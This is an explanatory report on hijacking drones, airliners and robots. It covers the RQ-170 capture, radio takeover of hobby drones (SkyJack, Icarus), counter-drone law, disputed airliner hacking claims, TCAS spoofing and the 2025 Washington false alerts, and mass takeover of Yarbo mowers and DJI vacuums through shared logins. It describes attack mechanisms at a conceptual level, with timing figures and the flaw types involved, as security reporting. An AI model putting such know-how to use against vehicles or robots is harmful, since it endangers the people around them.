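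Military drones have no pilot on board, but they need many people on the ground. Pilots fly them from control stations that may be on another continent, planners work out the routes, and airfield crews fuel, arm, launch and service the aircraft. The Sentinel's squadron swapped the aircraft's data computers depending on which agency it was flying for, according to Government Executive, and some of the onboard software was designed to corrupt itself if the communications system did not receive the proper checks.

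A hijacker who got past all this in mid-flight would have only the remaining fuel and a few missiles. The drone would then need an airfield and a crew willing to reload it. The owner has both, and can also shoot the drone down. So an attacker without people of its own could use an armed drone once at most, unless it also controlled the base.

### How likely is it that Iran did it?

The most likely cause is a fault, an operator's mistake or both, with no Iranian involvement, at perhaps three chances in four. There is about one chance in five that Iran jammed the link and the drone then failed to return to base for some other reason, since jamming is feasible and the American investigators never reproduced the fault they proposed. The engineer's full account has about one chance in twenty, because it requires a receiver that fell back on the open signal, software that accepted a jump of 800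 km, and a landing site that suited both. These estimates are rough, partly because both governments are secretive. The US Air Force still releases very little about the aircraft (Trevithick (2026), in *New Details About Secretive RQ-170 Sentinel Drone Squadron Shared With New Award*).

The Americans could settle part of the question by publishing the last data they received from the drone. Rising noise on the link before it failed would point to jamming, and a satellite position that diverged from the inertial one would point to forged signals. Iran may hold better evidence. In February 2013 an IRGC general said that his side had "fully decoded" the drone's data, and Iran released video that it said showed the aircraft landing at Kandahar. If Iran did decode all the data, it should also be able to produce the drone's record of where its navigation system placed it when it touched down. An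 entry showing Kandahar would strongly support the engineer's account, provided that independent specialists could check the original memory, because a log is easy to fake. Iran could also demonstrate the technique on an MQM-170 in front of foreign witnesses.

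## Can consumer drones be taken over through their radio link?

Consumer drones can be taken over through their radio link if the link doesn't properly check who is sending the commands. Researchers have taken over two families of hobby aircraft this way, and at least one company sells police forces a system that it says does the same to unwelcome drones. This comes closer to real hijacking than anything researchers have done with false satellite signals, because the attacker's commands replace the pilot's. That counts as full steering on the scale of control, and on some models the attacker also gets the camera picture. But the attacker has to be close by and must already understand that type of drone, and some drones have no radio link to take over.

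### How a drone recognises its controller

Hobby drones share crowded radio bands with Wi-Fi routers and with each other, so each one needs a way to pick out its own controller's messages. The owner sets this up by pairing the drone with the controller, which hobbyists call binding. During pairing, the two devices agree on a secret number that both store. Many systems also use this number to work out a hopping pattern, the order in which the devices jump between radio channels many times a second. Because both follow the same pattern, they switch channels together, and noise on one channel interrupts them only briefly.

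Frequency hopping is mainly meant to keep the radio link working in a crowded band rather than to keep attackers out, though a stranger who doesn't know the pattern picks up only fragments. Someone who works out the secret behind the pattern can follow it and send the drone messages that look like its owner's.

How hard that is depends partly on the secret's length. An n-bit secret has 2ⁿ possible values. At a thousand guesses a second, trying every 16-bit secret (65,536 of them) takes about a minute. Even at a trillion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit secret would take about ten billion billion years.

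A long secret helps only if the drone uses it to check commands. With strong authentication, the controller attaches to every command a code that only a holder of the secret could calculate, and the drone ignores commands without a valid code. Encryption scrambles messages so that strangers can't read them, but it doesn't by itself prove who sent them.

Cheap drones often lack authentication or encryption. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026), a study of three models from the brand Holy Stone, cites earlier research that found control channels without authentication on some drones, and unencrypted commands and exposed video on Holy Stone drones.

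### SkyJack and Icarus

In December 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar released SkyJack, a drone that hijacks other drones. He used a Parrot AR.Drone 2, a quadcopter that cost about $200 and was flown from a phone or tablet over Wi-Fi. Parrot had neither encrypted nor authenticated the connection. According to Machine Design's *You knew this was coming* (2013), Kamkar's drone searched for the wireless signal of a nearby drone, disconnected its owner and then posed as the owner. The hijacker could then fly the captured drone and see through its camera. Kamkar published the design, so others could test it. He told Rash (2013) that it worked only on Parrot's products.

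Three years later Jonathan Andersson, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, presented a more general attack at a conference in Japan. His radio transmitter, Icarus, could take over aircraft that use DSMx, a frequency-hopping protocol for hobby controllers, according to SiliconANGLE's *New device can hijack consumer drones using widespread vulnerability* (2016). Icarus observed the link and tried possible values until it found the shared secret. It could then shut out the owner's controller and send its own commands, Security Affairs reported. Unlike a jammer, Icarus gave the attacker full control of the flight, as Engadget's *'Icarus' machine can commandeer a drone mid-flight* (2016) notes.

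Andersson did not expect an easy fix, because closing the gap meant updating the software in the receivers, which many drones do not allow, and because manufacturers sell transmitters and receivers separately as well as in complete models. When researchers hijacked the Jeep, the phone carrier could block the attack route for every car at once. A hobby drone communicates directly with its controller, so no company in between could do the same.

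Drones from DJI, the Chinese company that makes the Phantom and Mavic, also broadcast an identification message that strangers can read, separately from the control link. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) describes how an open-source project learned to decode the message, and reports that the broadcast continued on its own channel even when the user moved the control link to a different band. According to the Holy Stone study, the message contains enough to identify the operator. Reading it doesn't let anyone fly the drone, but police may find the pilot's identity more useful than control of the aircraft.

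### Takeover as a product

D-Fend Solutions, an Israeli company, sells a system called EnforceAir that detects a drone by its radio signals, identifies it, takes over the link and lands the drone. Above a stadium, this has advantages over shooting the drone down or jamming it. Falling debris makes shooting a drone down dangerous, security executives told Reuters for *FIFA World Cup 2026 security races to counter drone risks* (2026). A jammed drone may hover above the crowd, and the jammer may disrupt other people's radios.

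A company has good reason to keep its takeover methods secret, because drone makers could fix any vulnerability they knew about. But secrecy also makes the company's claims hard to check.

In September 2021, INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested seventeen counter-drone systems at Oslo's Gardermoen airport while flights continued. D-Fend Solutions (2021) announced afterwards that its EnforceAir system had taken control of a drone and landed it safely. INTERPOL (2022) lists D-Fend's equipment among the passive detectors, which only listen, and says its four tests assessed passive, active, multi-sensor and jamming systems. None of these categories covers takeover. The landing may well have happened, but the claim rests on the company's word. The conditions also favoured the suppliers, because their own trained staff operated the equipment against unmodified, shop-bought drones.

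The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, ran a longer programme at five airports. Lyons and Patterson (2024), in *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process*, report 14,772 flights with a fleet of 42 drones. About 62% of the technologies for detecting drones completed the programme, but only three of the nine for stopping them did. Technologies failed mainly because of radio problems and poor performance.

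Radio takeover was among the types the FAA evaluated, but Lyons and Patterson don't name the vendors that passed. McNabb (2023) reports in *Protecting Airports from Rogue Drones* that D-Fend announced in December 2023 that its system had succeeded at a second of these airports. Completing the programme also doesn't show that a system can land drones reliably, and the FAA was still analysing the systems' performance, according to Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results*.

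INTERPOL now flies up to ten drones at once in its tests of counter-drone systems, and it warns police that some systems cost up to $10 million (INTERPOL, *Defending against drones in the air and at sea*). In July 2026 the US Transportation Security Administration tested several systems at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, while FAA staff recorded the radio emissions of each one that could stop a drone (Chen (2026), in *TSA cUAS Testing Support*). Independently measured takeover success rates for each drone model would be better evidence than the companies' announcements.

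### The 2026 World Cup

The 2026 World Cup was the largest public use of counter-drone equipment in the United States. A White House official said all 78 U.S. matches had it (ABC News, *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology*, 2026). The FBI seized more than 700 drones (Putman, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026), but these figures don't show how many drones were taken over in the air.

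Halfway through the 2026 World Cup, officials reported 1,139 drone detections, over 300 "mitigations" and over 500 seizures (Gulf News, *More than 1,000 drones detected since start of World Cup*, 2026). Andrew Giuliani, the White House official in charge of the tournament, said they had neutralised the drones without force but did not explain how. Seizures outnumbered mitigations, so agents must have collected many drones without stopping them in flight.

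FOX 5 Atlanta's *Federal agents target unauthorized drones flying over FIFA World Cup venues* suggests how agents seized the drones. They used Remote ID, a broadcast that works like a digital licence plate, to find the pilots on the ground, then confiscated their equipment. They seized 95 drones in Atlanta alone. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said "we took down over 700 drones", as quoted in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Successful Counter-Drone Efforts Helped Keep Millions of Fans Safe* (2026). His figure matches the number of seizures, so it probably includes drones that pilots handed over.

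D-Fend Solutions (2026) says that agencies in all three host countries used EnforceAir widely during the tournament, and that more than twenty public safety agencies have adopted it. It quotes an Atlanta police sergeant who credits the system with improving his force's ability to "detect and respond to" drones, which could mean taking over a drone or going to find its pilot. The venues also had other equipment, including interceptor drones that fire nets (Rojas (2026), in *Net-Firing Drones Will Guard the 2026 World Cup’s US Stadiums*). The published numbers are consistent with EnforceAir having landed dozens of drones or hardly any.

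### Who may take over a drone

Until recently, American law expressly allowed only four federal departments (Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice) to take control of somebody else's drone. The SAFER SKIES Act, signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, extended this power to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison authorities, who may use it against drones that pose a credible threat to people, major events, prisons or critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't give it to stadium owners or the public. Local agencies' authority expires at the end of 2031, according to the FCC (2026), the federal radio regulator.

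The detailed rule took effect on 1 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that it divides the work into two tiers. Officers can earn the certificate for detecting drones and warning their pilots online. To take over, disable or destroy a drone, they must train in person at the FBI's counter-drone centre, and an officer with only the lower certificate may not do these things even in an emergency. An agency normally has to do the following:

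- notify the FBI at least 30 days before an operation, and submit a plan at least 7 days before
- tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching the system on, or as soon as practically possible
- report within 48 hours after taking action against a drone

An agency that knowingly skips the required coordination can face a fine of up to $100,000 per violation. Agencies may use only approved categories of technology and, once the government has approved specific products in a category, only those products. The notice periods suit planned events, such as football matches, better than unexpected drones.

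Radio law adds another condition, a long-standing ban on deliberately interfering with licensed radio communications. On 2 July the FCC's staff gave qualifying agencies permission to transmit for 180 days, and ruled that the federal government's exemption from the ban covers them when they operate under the Act. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, challenged this in August. It argues that Congress could have exempted local agencies but did not, and that the federal exemption covers only those acting as agents of the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA wants the FCC to add safeguards against interference, and at the very least to start with a closely monitored trial.

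CTIA is mainly worried that jammers will disrupt its members' networks. This objection seems weaker against a takeover system that transmits only signals that the target drone will accept. D-Fend would probably lose less than jammer makers if CTIA won.

The Oslo exercise in Norway is one European comparison, though only for testing. The police, the airport operator, the aviation authority and the communications authority all took part, but INTERPOL still lists operating restrictions and equipment licensing among the difficulties in the exercise.

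### What defeats a takeover

A takeover system works only on radio links that its maker has analysed. In Oslo the radio detectors were better at spotting drones from the most popular manufacturers, because the suppliers had stored those signals in their libraries. INTERPOL warns that home-built or modified drones might have given different results. Takeover requires more knowledge than detection, because the system has to send signals in the drone's protocol as well as recognise it. If an update changes the protocol, the takeover system's maker may have to analyse it again.

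Range is also short. In the Oslo jamming test, pilots flew a DJI Mini 2 towards each jammer in steps of 100 metres until they lost control of it. Four jammers cut off control at distances between 300 and 800 metres, and another never did. A takeover transmitter faces a similar problem, because the drone must receive its signal as well as, or instead of, the owner's. A drone flying at 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second) covers 800 metres in 40 seconds and 300 metres in 15. In that time the system has to identify the drone and take over its link, and an officer may have to decide whether to use the system. City buildings shorten the range further. Takeover is harder still when several drones arrive together, because the system has to hold a separate link to each one until it lands.

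As with false satellite signals, an attacker working only over the internet would have to use someone else's transmitter. A police system for taking over drones would be suitable because it already has the protocols loaded, but the attacker would have to break into it first.

Armies in the Ukraine war have responded to unreliable radio links by changing their drones. Both sides now fly small attack drones that unreel a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture, so there is no radio link to jam or take over. The fibre adds weight, makes the drone less manoeuvrable, can snag or break, and limits the range to the length on the spool. Some drones can also lock on to a target with their camera and fly the last stretch without a pilot, so cutting the link near the target doesn't stop them. Russia similarly responded to false satellite signals by fitting better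 antennas.

| How the drone is controlled | Taking over the link | Jamming the link |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link with weak or no authentication | Possible once someone has analysed the protocol | Triggers the failsafe |
| Radio link with strong authentication | Fails unless the maker made a mistake elsewhere | Triggers the failsafe |
| Optical fibre | No radio link to take over | No effect |
| Flies itself to a stored destination or a target it has recognised | No commands to replace | Little or no effect |

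Drones that use a fibre-optic cable or fly themselves can still be hijacked, but their weak point is on the ground. A fibre-optic drone follows the commands its pilot's equipment sends down the cable, and a drone that flies itself goes where somebody told it to go before take-off. An attacker would have to get into the pilot's computer or change the stored target. That takes different skills from imitating a radio, and the attacker may not need to be anywhere near the drone.

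## Has anyone hacked an airliner's flight controls?

Nobody has publicly shown that an outsider can move an airliner's flight controls. Four well-known claims since 2013 suggest partial progress, but the evidence for them comes from a laboratory, a parked aircraft, some exposed code and an FBI document. Outsiders have had more effect on airliners in flight by giving pilots false information. In March 2025, several crews approaching Washington received false collision warnings with instructions to descend. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, blamed a government counter-drone system.

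### The networks inside an airliner

Engineers divide an airliner's computers into domains. The flight-control domain flies and navigates the aircraft and manages the engines. The airline-information domain holds manuals, fault reports and other information for crews and mechanics. The passenger domain runs the seat-back screens and cabin Wi-Fi. Manufacturers keep the domains separate because any passenger with a laptop can try to get into the cabin systems.

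The separation can't be complete, because a seat-back map needs the aircraft's position from the navigation computers, and mechanics want fault reports from the flight computers. Gateways therefore connect the domains and should pass only approved data, much like the gateway in the Jeep.

*Arm IDA and Cross Check* (Santamarta, 2019) quotes the FAA as noting in 2008 that the Boeing 787's network design differed from that of existing aircraft, partly because of its new connections for passengers. The FAA responded by setting extra requirements for the 787, called special conditions, to keep passengers out of the aircraft's other systems.

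An attacker could also try to reach the flight computers through their software updates. Mechanics load these files from a laptop or through the aircraft's maintenance system, normally on the ground. An attacker who altered a file before it reached the aircraft wouldn't need to cross from the passenger network. The researchers who infected garage equipment in 2011 used the same idea on cars. The attack works only if the flight computer accepts a file without checking who made it.

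### Teso's simulated aircraft

In April 2013, Hugo Teso, a consultant at the German security company n.runs, instead targeted the flight management system, the computer that holds the planned route and calculates how to follow it. *Aircraft Hacking* (Teso, 2013) describes sending data to it through ACARS, a text-message service between aircraft and the ground. Teso also presented an app called PlaneSploit and suggested that the autopilot would act on false data and change the aircraft's heading, pitch or altitude.

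The FAA replied that the technique "does not work on certified flight hardware" (Aviation Today, 2013). Its European counterpart, EASA, and a spokesman for Honeywell, which makes the system, said that Teso had used a training simulator on a PC (The Christian Science Monitor's *Hijack an airplane with a phone*). In his slides, Teso mentions "virtual airplanes" but also claims that he used real aircraft code and hardware, some of it from eBay.

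Both sides agree that he had no real aircraft. It is harder to judge whether his method would have worked on certified equipment, because a training program may share some of that equipment's faults. The FAA's other objection is stronger. According to Dark Reading's *FAA Dismisses Android App Airplane Takeover*, the agency said the technique couldn't take control of the autopilot or stop a pilot from overriding it. Even if the FAA was wrong about the autopilot, an attacker would have steered the aircraft only until the crew noticed and took over.

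### What Chris Roberts told the FBI

In April 2015 Chris Roberts, of the security firm One World Labs, joked about hacking the United Airlines aircraft he was flying on. The FBI detained and questioned him and confiscated his computer equipment, according to Fortune (2015).

The agent's search warrant application contains a far more serious claim. According to SecurityWeek, the agent wrote that Roberts said he had broken into entertainment systems 15 to 20 times between 2011 and 2014 by connecting his laptop to the electronics box under a passenger seat. By this account, he overwrote code on the computer that manages thrust during one flight and ordered a climb, and one engine responded, moving the aircraft sideways.

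If this is true, Roberts changed a passenger aircraft's movement in flight. After a flight from Chicago to Philadelphia, FBI agents inspected the box under his seat and concluded that someone had tampered with it. That supports the claim that he reached the entertainment equipment, but it isn't evidence that he affected the engine. Roberts said the FBI had taken his statements out of context (Slashdot's *FBI Alleges Security Researcher Tampered With a Plane's Flight Control Systems* (2015)), and Softpedia's *Chris Roberts admits to in-flight hacking, context not clear* points out that the agent had selected them from a much larger body of material to get the warrant.

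An unexpected change of thrust on one engine should appear on the flight data recorder, and the pilots would probably have noticed it. None of these accounts mentions such a recording or a crew report, so the claim is weak evidence that anyone can control the engines from a passenger seat.

### A parked Boeing 757

Robert Hickey, who managed aviation research at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a conference in November 2017 that his team had received a Boeing 757 on 19 September 2016 and that within two days he had achieved a "remote, non-cooperative, penetration". According to Aviation Today (2017), he said that nobody had touched the aircraft, that he had no insider helping him, and that he had used equipment that could pass through airport security. The aircraft was parked at the airport in Atlantic City, New Jersey, and the team got in through its radio communications, according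 to CBS News' *Experts working with Homeland Security hacked into Boeing 757*.

The details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which system the team entered. Boeing insists that it wasn't one that controls flight (Business Insider's *A Boeing 757 was hacked and now DHS is worried*). Boeing had an obvious interest in saying so, but its statement is compatible with Hickey's word "penetration", which could also describe breaking into a communications unit. AIN's *Boeing 757 Hacked in DHS Test* (2018) reports that the researchers themselves saw no major risk to airlines for the time being because the attack took so much expertise.

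### The 787's code

Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found part of the 787's software on a public internet server. He found several flaws in the code for the system that runs maintenance applications. IOActive's *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (2019) claimed to present "the first plausible, detailed public attack paths" to an airliner's avionics, from the entertainment system or from networks outside the aircraft.

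Boeing answered that these scenarios couldn't affect any critical system, and the FAA also disputed the claims (ABC7 Chicago's *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says* (2019)). According to Professional Security, Boeing's engineers tried to exploit the flaws in a laboratory and on a 787 in flight mode, but the aircraft's other defences stopped them. Santamarta admitted that he had no 787 and couldn't confirm that the attack would work.

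The dispute is about whether an attacker could use a flaw in one component to get through all the others. Unlike Santamarta's reading of the code, Boeing's test addresses that question directly, although Boeing was testing its own product. Other specialists who reviewed his findings thought a full attack was "far from a material threat", but still saw the flaws as a sign that Boeing paid too little attention to security, according to WIRED's *A Boeing Code Leak Exposes Security Flaws Deep in a 787's Guts*.

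Santamarta later wrote on his site, Reversemode (2022), that he had signed a confidentiality agreement to discuss the technical details with Boeing, but that the discussions never happened. An independent test on a 787 would be more convincing than either side's account.

### Forging an aircraft that isn't there

An attacker may be able to move an airliner without getting into its computers. Almost every commercial aircraft must carry the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns the crew of nearby aircraft. If a collision seems imminent, it tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they must obey at once, even if air traffic control has told them to do something else.

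TCAS sends out a radio query, and the other aircraft's transponder (a radio that answers such queries) waits for a fixed time before it replies. The system works out the distance from the delay:

distance = speed of light × (time until the reply − fixed wait) ÷ 2

The exchange doesn't prove who sent the reply. A forger can seem closer than they are by answering early, but light travels so fast that the answer has to come within microseconds. One earlier attempt was more than a thousand times too slow.

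Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, were the first to make a collision-avoidance system issue an order to avoid a fake aircraft, using certified equipment inside a shielded box. Their transmitter could reply 28 microseconds early, which makes the fake aircraft appear 4.2 km closer than the transmitter is. A transmitter 4.2 km away could therefore imitate an aircraft at the victim's own position. When they simulated an approaching aircraft, the display showed it within about 125 metres of the intended position, and the system issued the order when the aircraft appeared to be about 800 metres away.

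An airliner at cruising speed covers 4.2 km in about 16 seconds, and the researchers estimated an 80% chance of triggering an avoidance order in that time. They also found a way to switch the avoidance orders off, which worked every time.

The researchers tested these attacks with no other aircraft on the same frequency. A real attacker would have to pick out the victim's signals from everyone else's, transmit with enough power and know the aircraft's position precisely. In an advisory published on 21 January 2025 after consulting the FAA, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, concluded that the vulnerabilities were "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting" (CISA (2025)). Airlines can prevent the switching-off attack by upgrading the transponder or moving to a newer avoidance system, ACAS X, but CISA listed no remedy for the false-aircraft attack (CISA's *Traffic Alert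 and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025)).

The newer system, ACAS X, also appears vulnerable. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues simulated attacks on it and found that an attacker could trigger an alert in 44% of cases, with an average altitude change of 590 feet (180 metres). At lower altitudes the success rate rose to 79%.

### Washington, 1 March 2025

Less than six weeks after CISA's advisory, pilots approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington began reporting collision warnings for an aircraft that nobody could see and the controllers' radar didn't show. Over about three hours, ten aircraft received alerts, eight of them received orders to descend, and three broke off their landings.

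Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, reconstructed the events from radio recordings and from the messages that aircraft broadcast when TCAS gives an order. Of 110 such messages, 106 placed the intruder at 2,300 feet on the standard pressure scale. All of them listed it as having an older type of transponder, which is easier to imitate than the type in the 2024 experiment. The researchers reproduced the effect in a controlled setting and argue that the pattern fits a deliberate attack. They traced the likely source to an area of 4.3 square kilometres, which their research group, CASD Lab (2026), says is near a restricted zone.

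The FAA's measurements of the radio spectrum had already pointed to another explanation, a counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The Secret Service had activated it without notifying the FAA and outside the limits they had agreed, according to a letter from two senior Democrats published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). Senator Ted Cruz also blamed the Navy for using the same band as TCAS despite earlier warnings. The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed Cruz's account when Cruz asked him about it (DroneXL (2025)). The Secret Service denied involvement (FLYING, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*).

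An accident seems much more likely than an attack, partly because a source near a restricted zone fits a security agency's equipment well. The recorded messages can show what the aircraft received, and perhaps roughly where the signal came from, but not what the sender intended. No one has publicly explained why a counter-drone system would produce such a steady false aircraft. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service, told congressional staff that it was investigating, and naming the system would help explain the false aircraft.

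Whatever the intention, an outside radio signal made several crews change their flight paths, which counts as a trigger on the scale of control. It also suggests that such alerts can happen outside a laboratory. The signal affected the flight controls only through the pilots, much as the false orders in Moscow moved taxis through their drivers.

### False messages and false positions

Controllers in many places also send pilots instructions as text. On 7 August 2026 CISA (2026) announced an advisory on flaws in this service. The service lacks authentication, so a rogue ground station could insert a false clearance to follow a route or change altitude (OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-71409* (2026)). A related flaw lets an attacker cut the text connection, which forces pilots and controllers back to voice (NVD's *CVE-2025-71410*). CISA again considers attacks outside a laboratory unlikely.

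False satellite positions already affect aircraft in ordinary service. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent surge in spoofing and tests how pilots respond when the equipment raises no alarm. The researchers put thirty student pilots in a simulator of a Cessna 172, a light aircraft, and falsified its instruments on three flights. In one scenario, based on a real case, pilots who followed the false data would arrive at the wrong airport.

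The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. The most experienced took 42 seconds and the beginners 52. Everyone at first seemed to suspect a failed instrument, and students at every level of experience tended to look for evidence that confirmed this guess. But experienced students were more likely to radio for help when unsure, and they ended up misled or in danger less often.

These results don't transfer easily to an airliner, which has two professional pilots and more instruments. The researchers deliberately left out backup systems and air traffic control, and they admit that some students took risks they wouldn't have taken in a real aircraft. In two of the three flights, the researchers also falsified the airspeed, which a real Cessna measures from air pressure, not satellites. The study is better evidence that pilots may not think of spoofing than that spoofing would bring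 down an aircraft.

### What the pilots and the backups contribute

Pilots can disconnect the autopilot, compare instruments, look out of the window and ask a controller where they are. Inertial sensors keep estimating the aircraft's position without satellites, and a controller's radar may show that it has left its route. An attacker who falsifies one source therefore depends on the crew not checking the others. In Washington the crews followed the avoidance procedures correctly and no aircraft came too close to another (OPSGROUP's *DC False Alerts*).

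Some aircraft also have mechanical controls that limit what an attacker could do. On the 757, cables connect the pilots' controls to the hydraulic units that move the main control surfaces, so an intruder in the entertainment or communications systems couldn't lock the crew out. The 787 transmits the pilots' movements electronically and has backup channels, but it depends more heavily on keeping its networks separate.

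Below about 1,000 feet (300 metres), TCAS gives warnings but no avoidance orders, so an attacker using forged signals can't make it order an airliner all the way down to the ground.

Regulators rely mainly on certification, which equipment must pass before it may fly. Certification protects better against faults than against forged messages, because the TCAS standard requires every unit to accept any correctly addressed message. This requirement lets old and new aircraft work together but makes authentication hard to add. The manufacturers that replied to the 2024 researchers acknowledged the attack but saw no need to act, since it would affect any system built to the standard. EASA said it would take the findings into account in future decisions. ACAS X should arrive in the 2030s and will have to remain compatible with TCAS for years afterward.

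## Can robots be taken over in large numbers?

Outsiders gained access to thousands of robots at once at least twice in 2026, both times through the maker's servers. In February an engineer who wanted to steer his own robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller accidentally gained control of nearly 7,000. In May a researcher in Germany showed that he had access to more than 11,000 robot lawn mowers, and he drove one over a journalist in the United States. Humanoid robots and robot dogs have had a Bluetooth flaw that lets a stranger nearby take control, and an infected robot may be able to infect others nearby. Such a worm probably threatens far fewer machines than a server flaw does, because Bluetooth has a short range and few robots stand close together.

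### A mower driven from Germany

Yarbo sells a $5,000 garden robot that drives on tank treads. Owners attach a mower, a leaf blower or a snowblower to it and control it with a phone app. The robot weighs about 200 pounds (90 kg) and has cameras.

Andreas Makris, an independent security researcher, studied the app and the robot's software in the spring of 2026. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes two demonstrations. In the first, Makris took over a robot that was mowing a field in upstate New York while Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, watched over video. As Makris dragged an on-screen joystick, the picture from the robot's camera turned with it.

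For the second, Hollister went to the home of Matt Petach, a retired network architect who owned a Yarbo and had agreed to the test. Makris, nearly 6,000 miles (about 9,600 km) away, took over the robot while it stood idle and again while it was mowing. Hollister then lay down in its path to see whether it would stop by itself. It drove onto him and pinned him to the ground until Makris backed it off.

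This counts as steering on the scale of control. Makris drove the 90 kg robot continuously from another continent, and could see through its cameras, correct its course and choose when to stop. Hughes could only move a Tesla back and forth, and the Jeep researchers could turn the steering wheel while the car moved at walking or jogging pace.

Makris ran the mower in reverse with its blades off, so the treads reached Hollister first. *Yarbo's robot mower* (Kaspersky, 2026) concludes from this test that the robot has no hardwired safety feature that reacts to obstacles. A single run in reverse can't prove that, because the robot may sense obstacles better when driving forward.

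There is less evidence for the claim about the emergency stop. Makris says that after someone presses the mower's red button, a hacker can release it with another command. TechSpot and Infobae repeat this as fact, but neither demonstration included it. It is still probably true, because Yarbo later accepted his core technical findings. A later section explains how to build a stop button that software can't release.

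The number of robots he could reach is also uncertain. Hollister reports that Makris was tracking over 11,000 worldwide, about 5,400 of them on a map of the United States and Europe. Kaspersky gives 6,000, and Fox News attributes roughly the same figure to Makris's report. The smaller number may come from an earlier count, but no outlet explains the difference.

Accounts of the stunt also disagree. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) reports that Makris ran himself over. TechRadar places the test in upstate New York, apparently merging the two demonstrations, and Kaspersky lists the robot as about 20 pounds heavier. Hollister's version is probably the most reliable, since he was the person under the robot.

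### Why one login opened every robot

A home router normally blocks incoming connections that nobody in the house asked for. A robot gets around this by contacting the maker's server and keeping the connection open. The owner's phone app contacts the same server, which passes its commands to the robot. Customers expect the app to work away from home, as The Verge observed in a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026), and makers usually meet that expectation by sending everything through their own servers.

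The server therefore has to check who is contacting it and whether that person owns the robot they want to command. Yarbo's server did neither properly. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-10557* (2026), the phone app contained the same login for every customer. Anyone who extracted it could read live data from every Yarbo robot and send commands to any robot whose serial number they knew.

The data stream also supplied the serial numbers. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) adds that removing the shared login wouldn't have been enough, because the server let any customer with a valid login address any robot, not just their own. The advisory credits a second researcher, Markus Lassfolk of the security firm Truesec, which suggests that the flaw wasn't especially hard to find.

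Makris could also get in through a hidden connection that Yarbo had put on every robot so that its engineers could log in and diagnose faults. The administrator password was the same on all of them, and if an owner changed it, the next update restored the old one. *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a security notice from the group AHA!, reports that the connection also survived a factory reset.

A shared password is convenient for a support department, which has only one to manage, but it also makes a large attack much easier. Breaking into 11,000 robots takes roughly 11,000 times as much work as breaking into one if each has its own password, but only a little more work than breaking into one if they all share the same password.

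Yarbo's server also made it easier to find a particular machine, a problem the Jeep researchers never solved. Each robot reported its GPS position, and Hollister drove to a house that Makris had located and saw the mower in the garden. Makris also identified twelve robots within 3 km of a major power plant. An attacker could use their cameras to watch the surroundings, but a mower sent to the plant would have to get out of its owner's garden and cross whatever lay in between.

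Makris had access to 11,000 robots, but one person with a joystick can't steer thousands of machines around different gardens at once. Hollister saw him drive two, one at a time, while watching a screen. Makris could probably have sent the whole fleet a simple order, such as to stop or to start a job. Software might be able to steer that many, and a later section discusses whether an AI could.

### How long Yarbo took to close the door

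According to AHA!, Makris first messaged Yarbo on 12 April. Customer support described the remote access as a safe and useful feature, and Yarbo told him that his robot was "completely secure and under your exclusive control". He published his findings on 7 May without waiting for a fix.

Researchers generally avoid publishing a flaw before it is fixed, because doing so also informs attackers. Makris argued that Yarbo had built in the access deliberately and wouldn't change it unless publicly shamed. Yarbo acted within a day of publication, after almost four weeks of reassurances, which supports his argument.

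Yarbo co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann confirmed the core findings and apologised in a company statement on 8 May (Yarbo, 2026). The company had temporarily disabled the hidden connections and reset the administrator passwords. Makris hadn't yet been able to check whether this locked him out, according to Hollister's *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower* (2026).

Yarbo at first planned to keep the remote connection for its own staff, who would need the owner's permission to use it. Hollister pointed out that the company had already claimed that only authorised staff could use the connection, yet someone who wasn't staff had just used it to run him over. Within days, Kohlmann told The Verge (2026) that Yarbo would install the connection only for owners who asked for it.

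The deeper repairs took about a month longer. In a first follow-up notice, online by 18 May, Yarbo said the old shared passwords no longer worked but it was still building separate ones for each robot. By 10 June Yarbo had given every robot its own certificate, a digital proof of identity, and the server let customers command only robots they owned or had permission to use. In July Kaspersky still thought it unclear whether Yarbo had fixed everything. CISA knew of no attacks that had used the flaws it described.

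An attacker who openly turned the mowers against people might therefore have had about a day before Yarbo cut the connection, much as Sprint cut off the Jeep. An attacker who stayed hidden could have kept access for longer, since the company didn't believe there was a problem. Either attacker would also have lost control of the mowers if a cyberattack had taken down the network.

### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners by accident

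Three months earlier, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, set out to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. Fortune (2026) describes how he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted a token, a digital pass meant to prove that he owned that one machine, but the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 machines in 24 countries.

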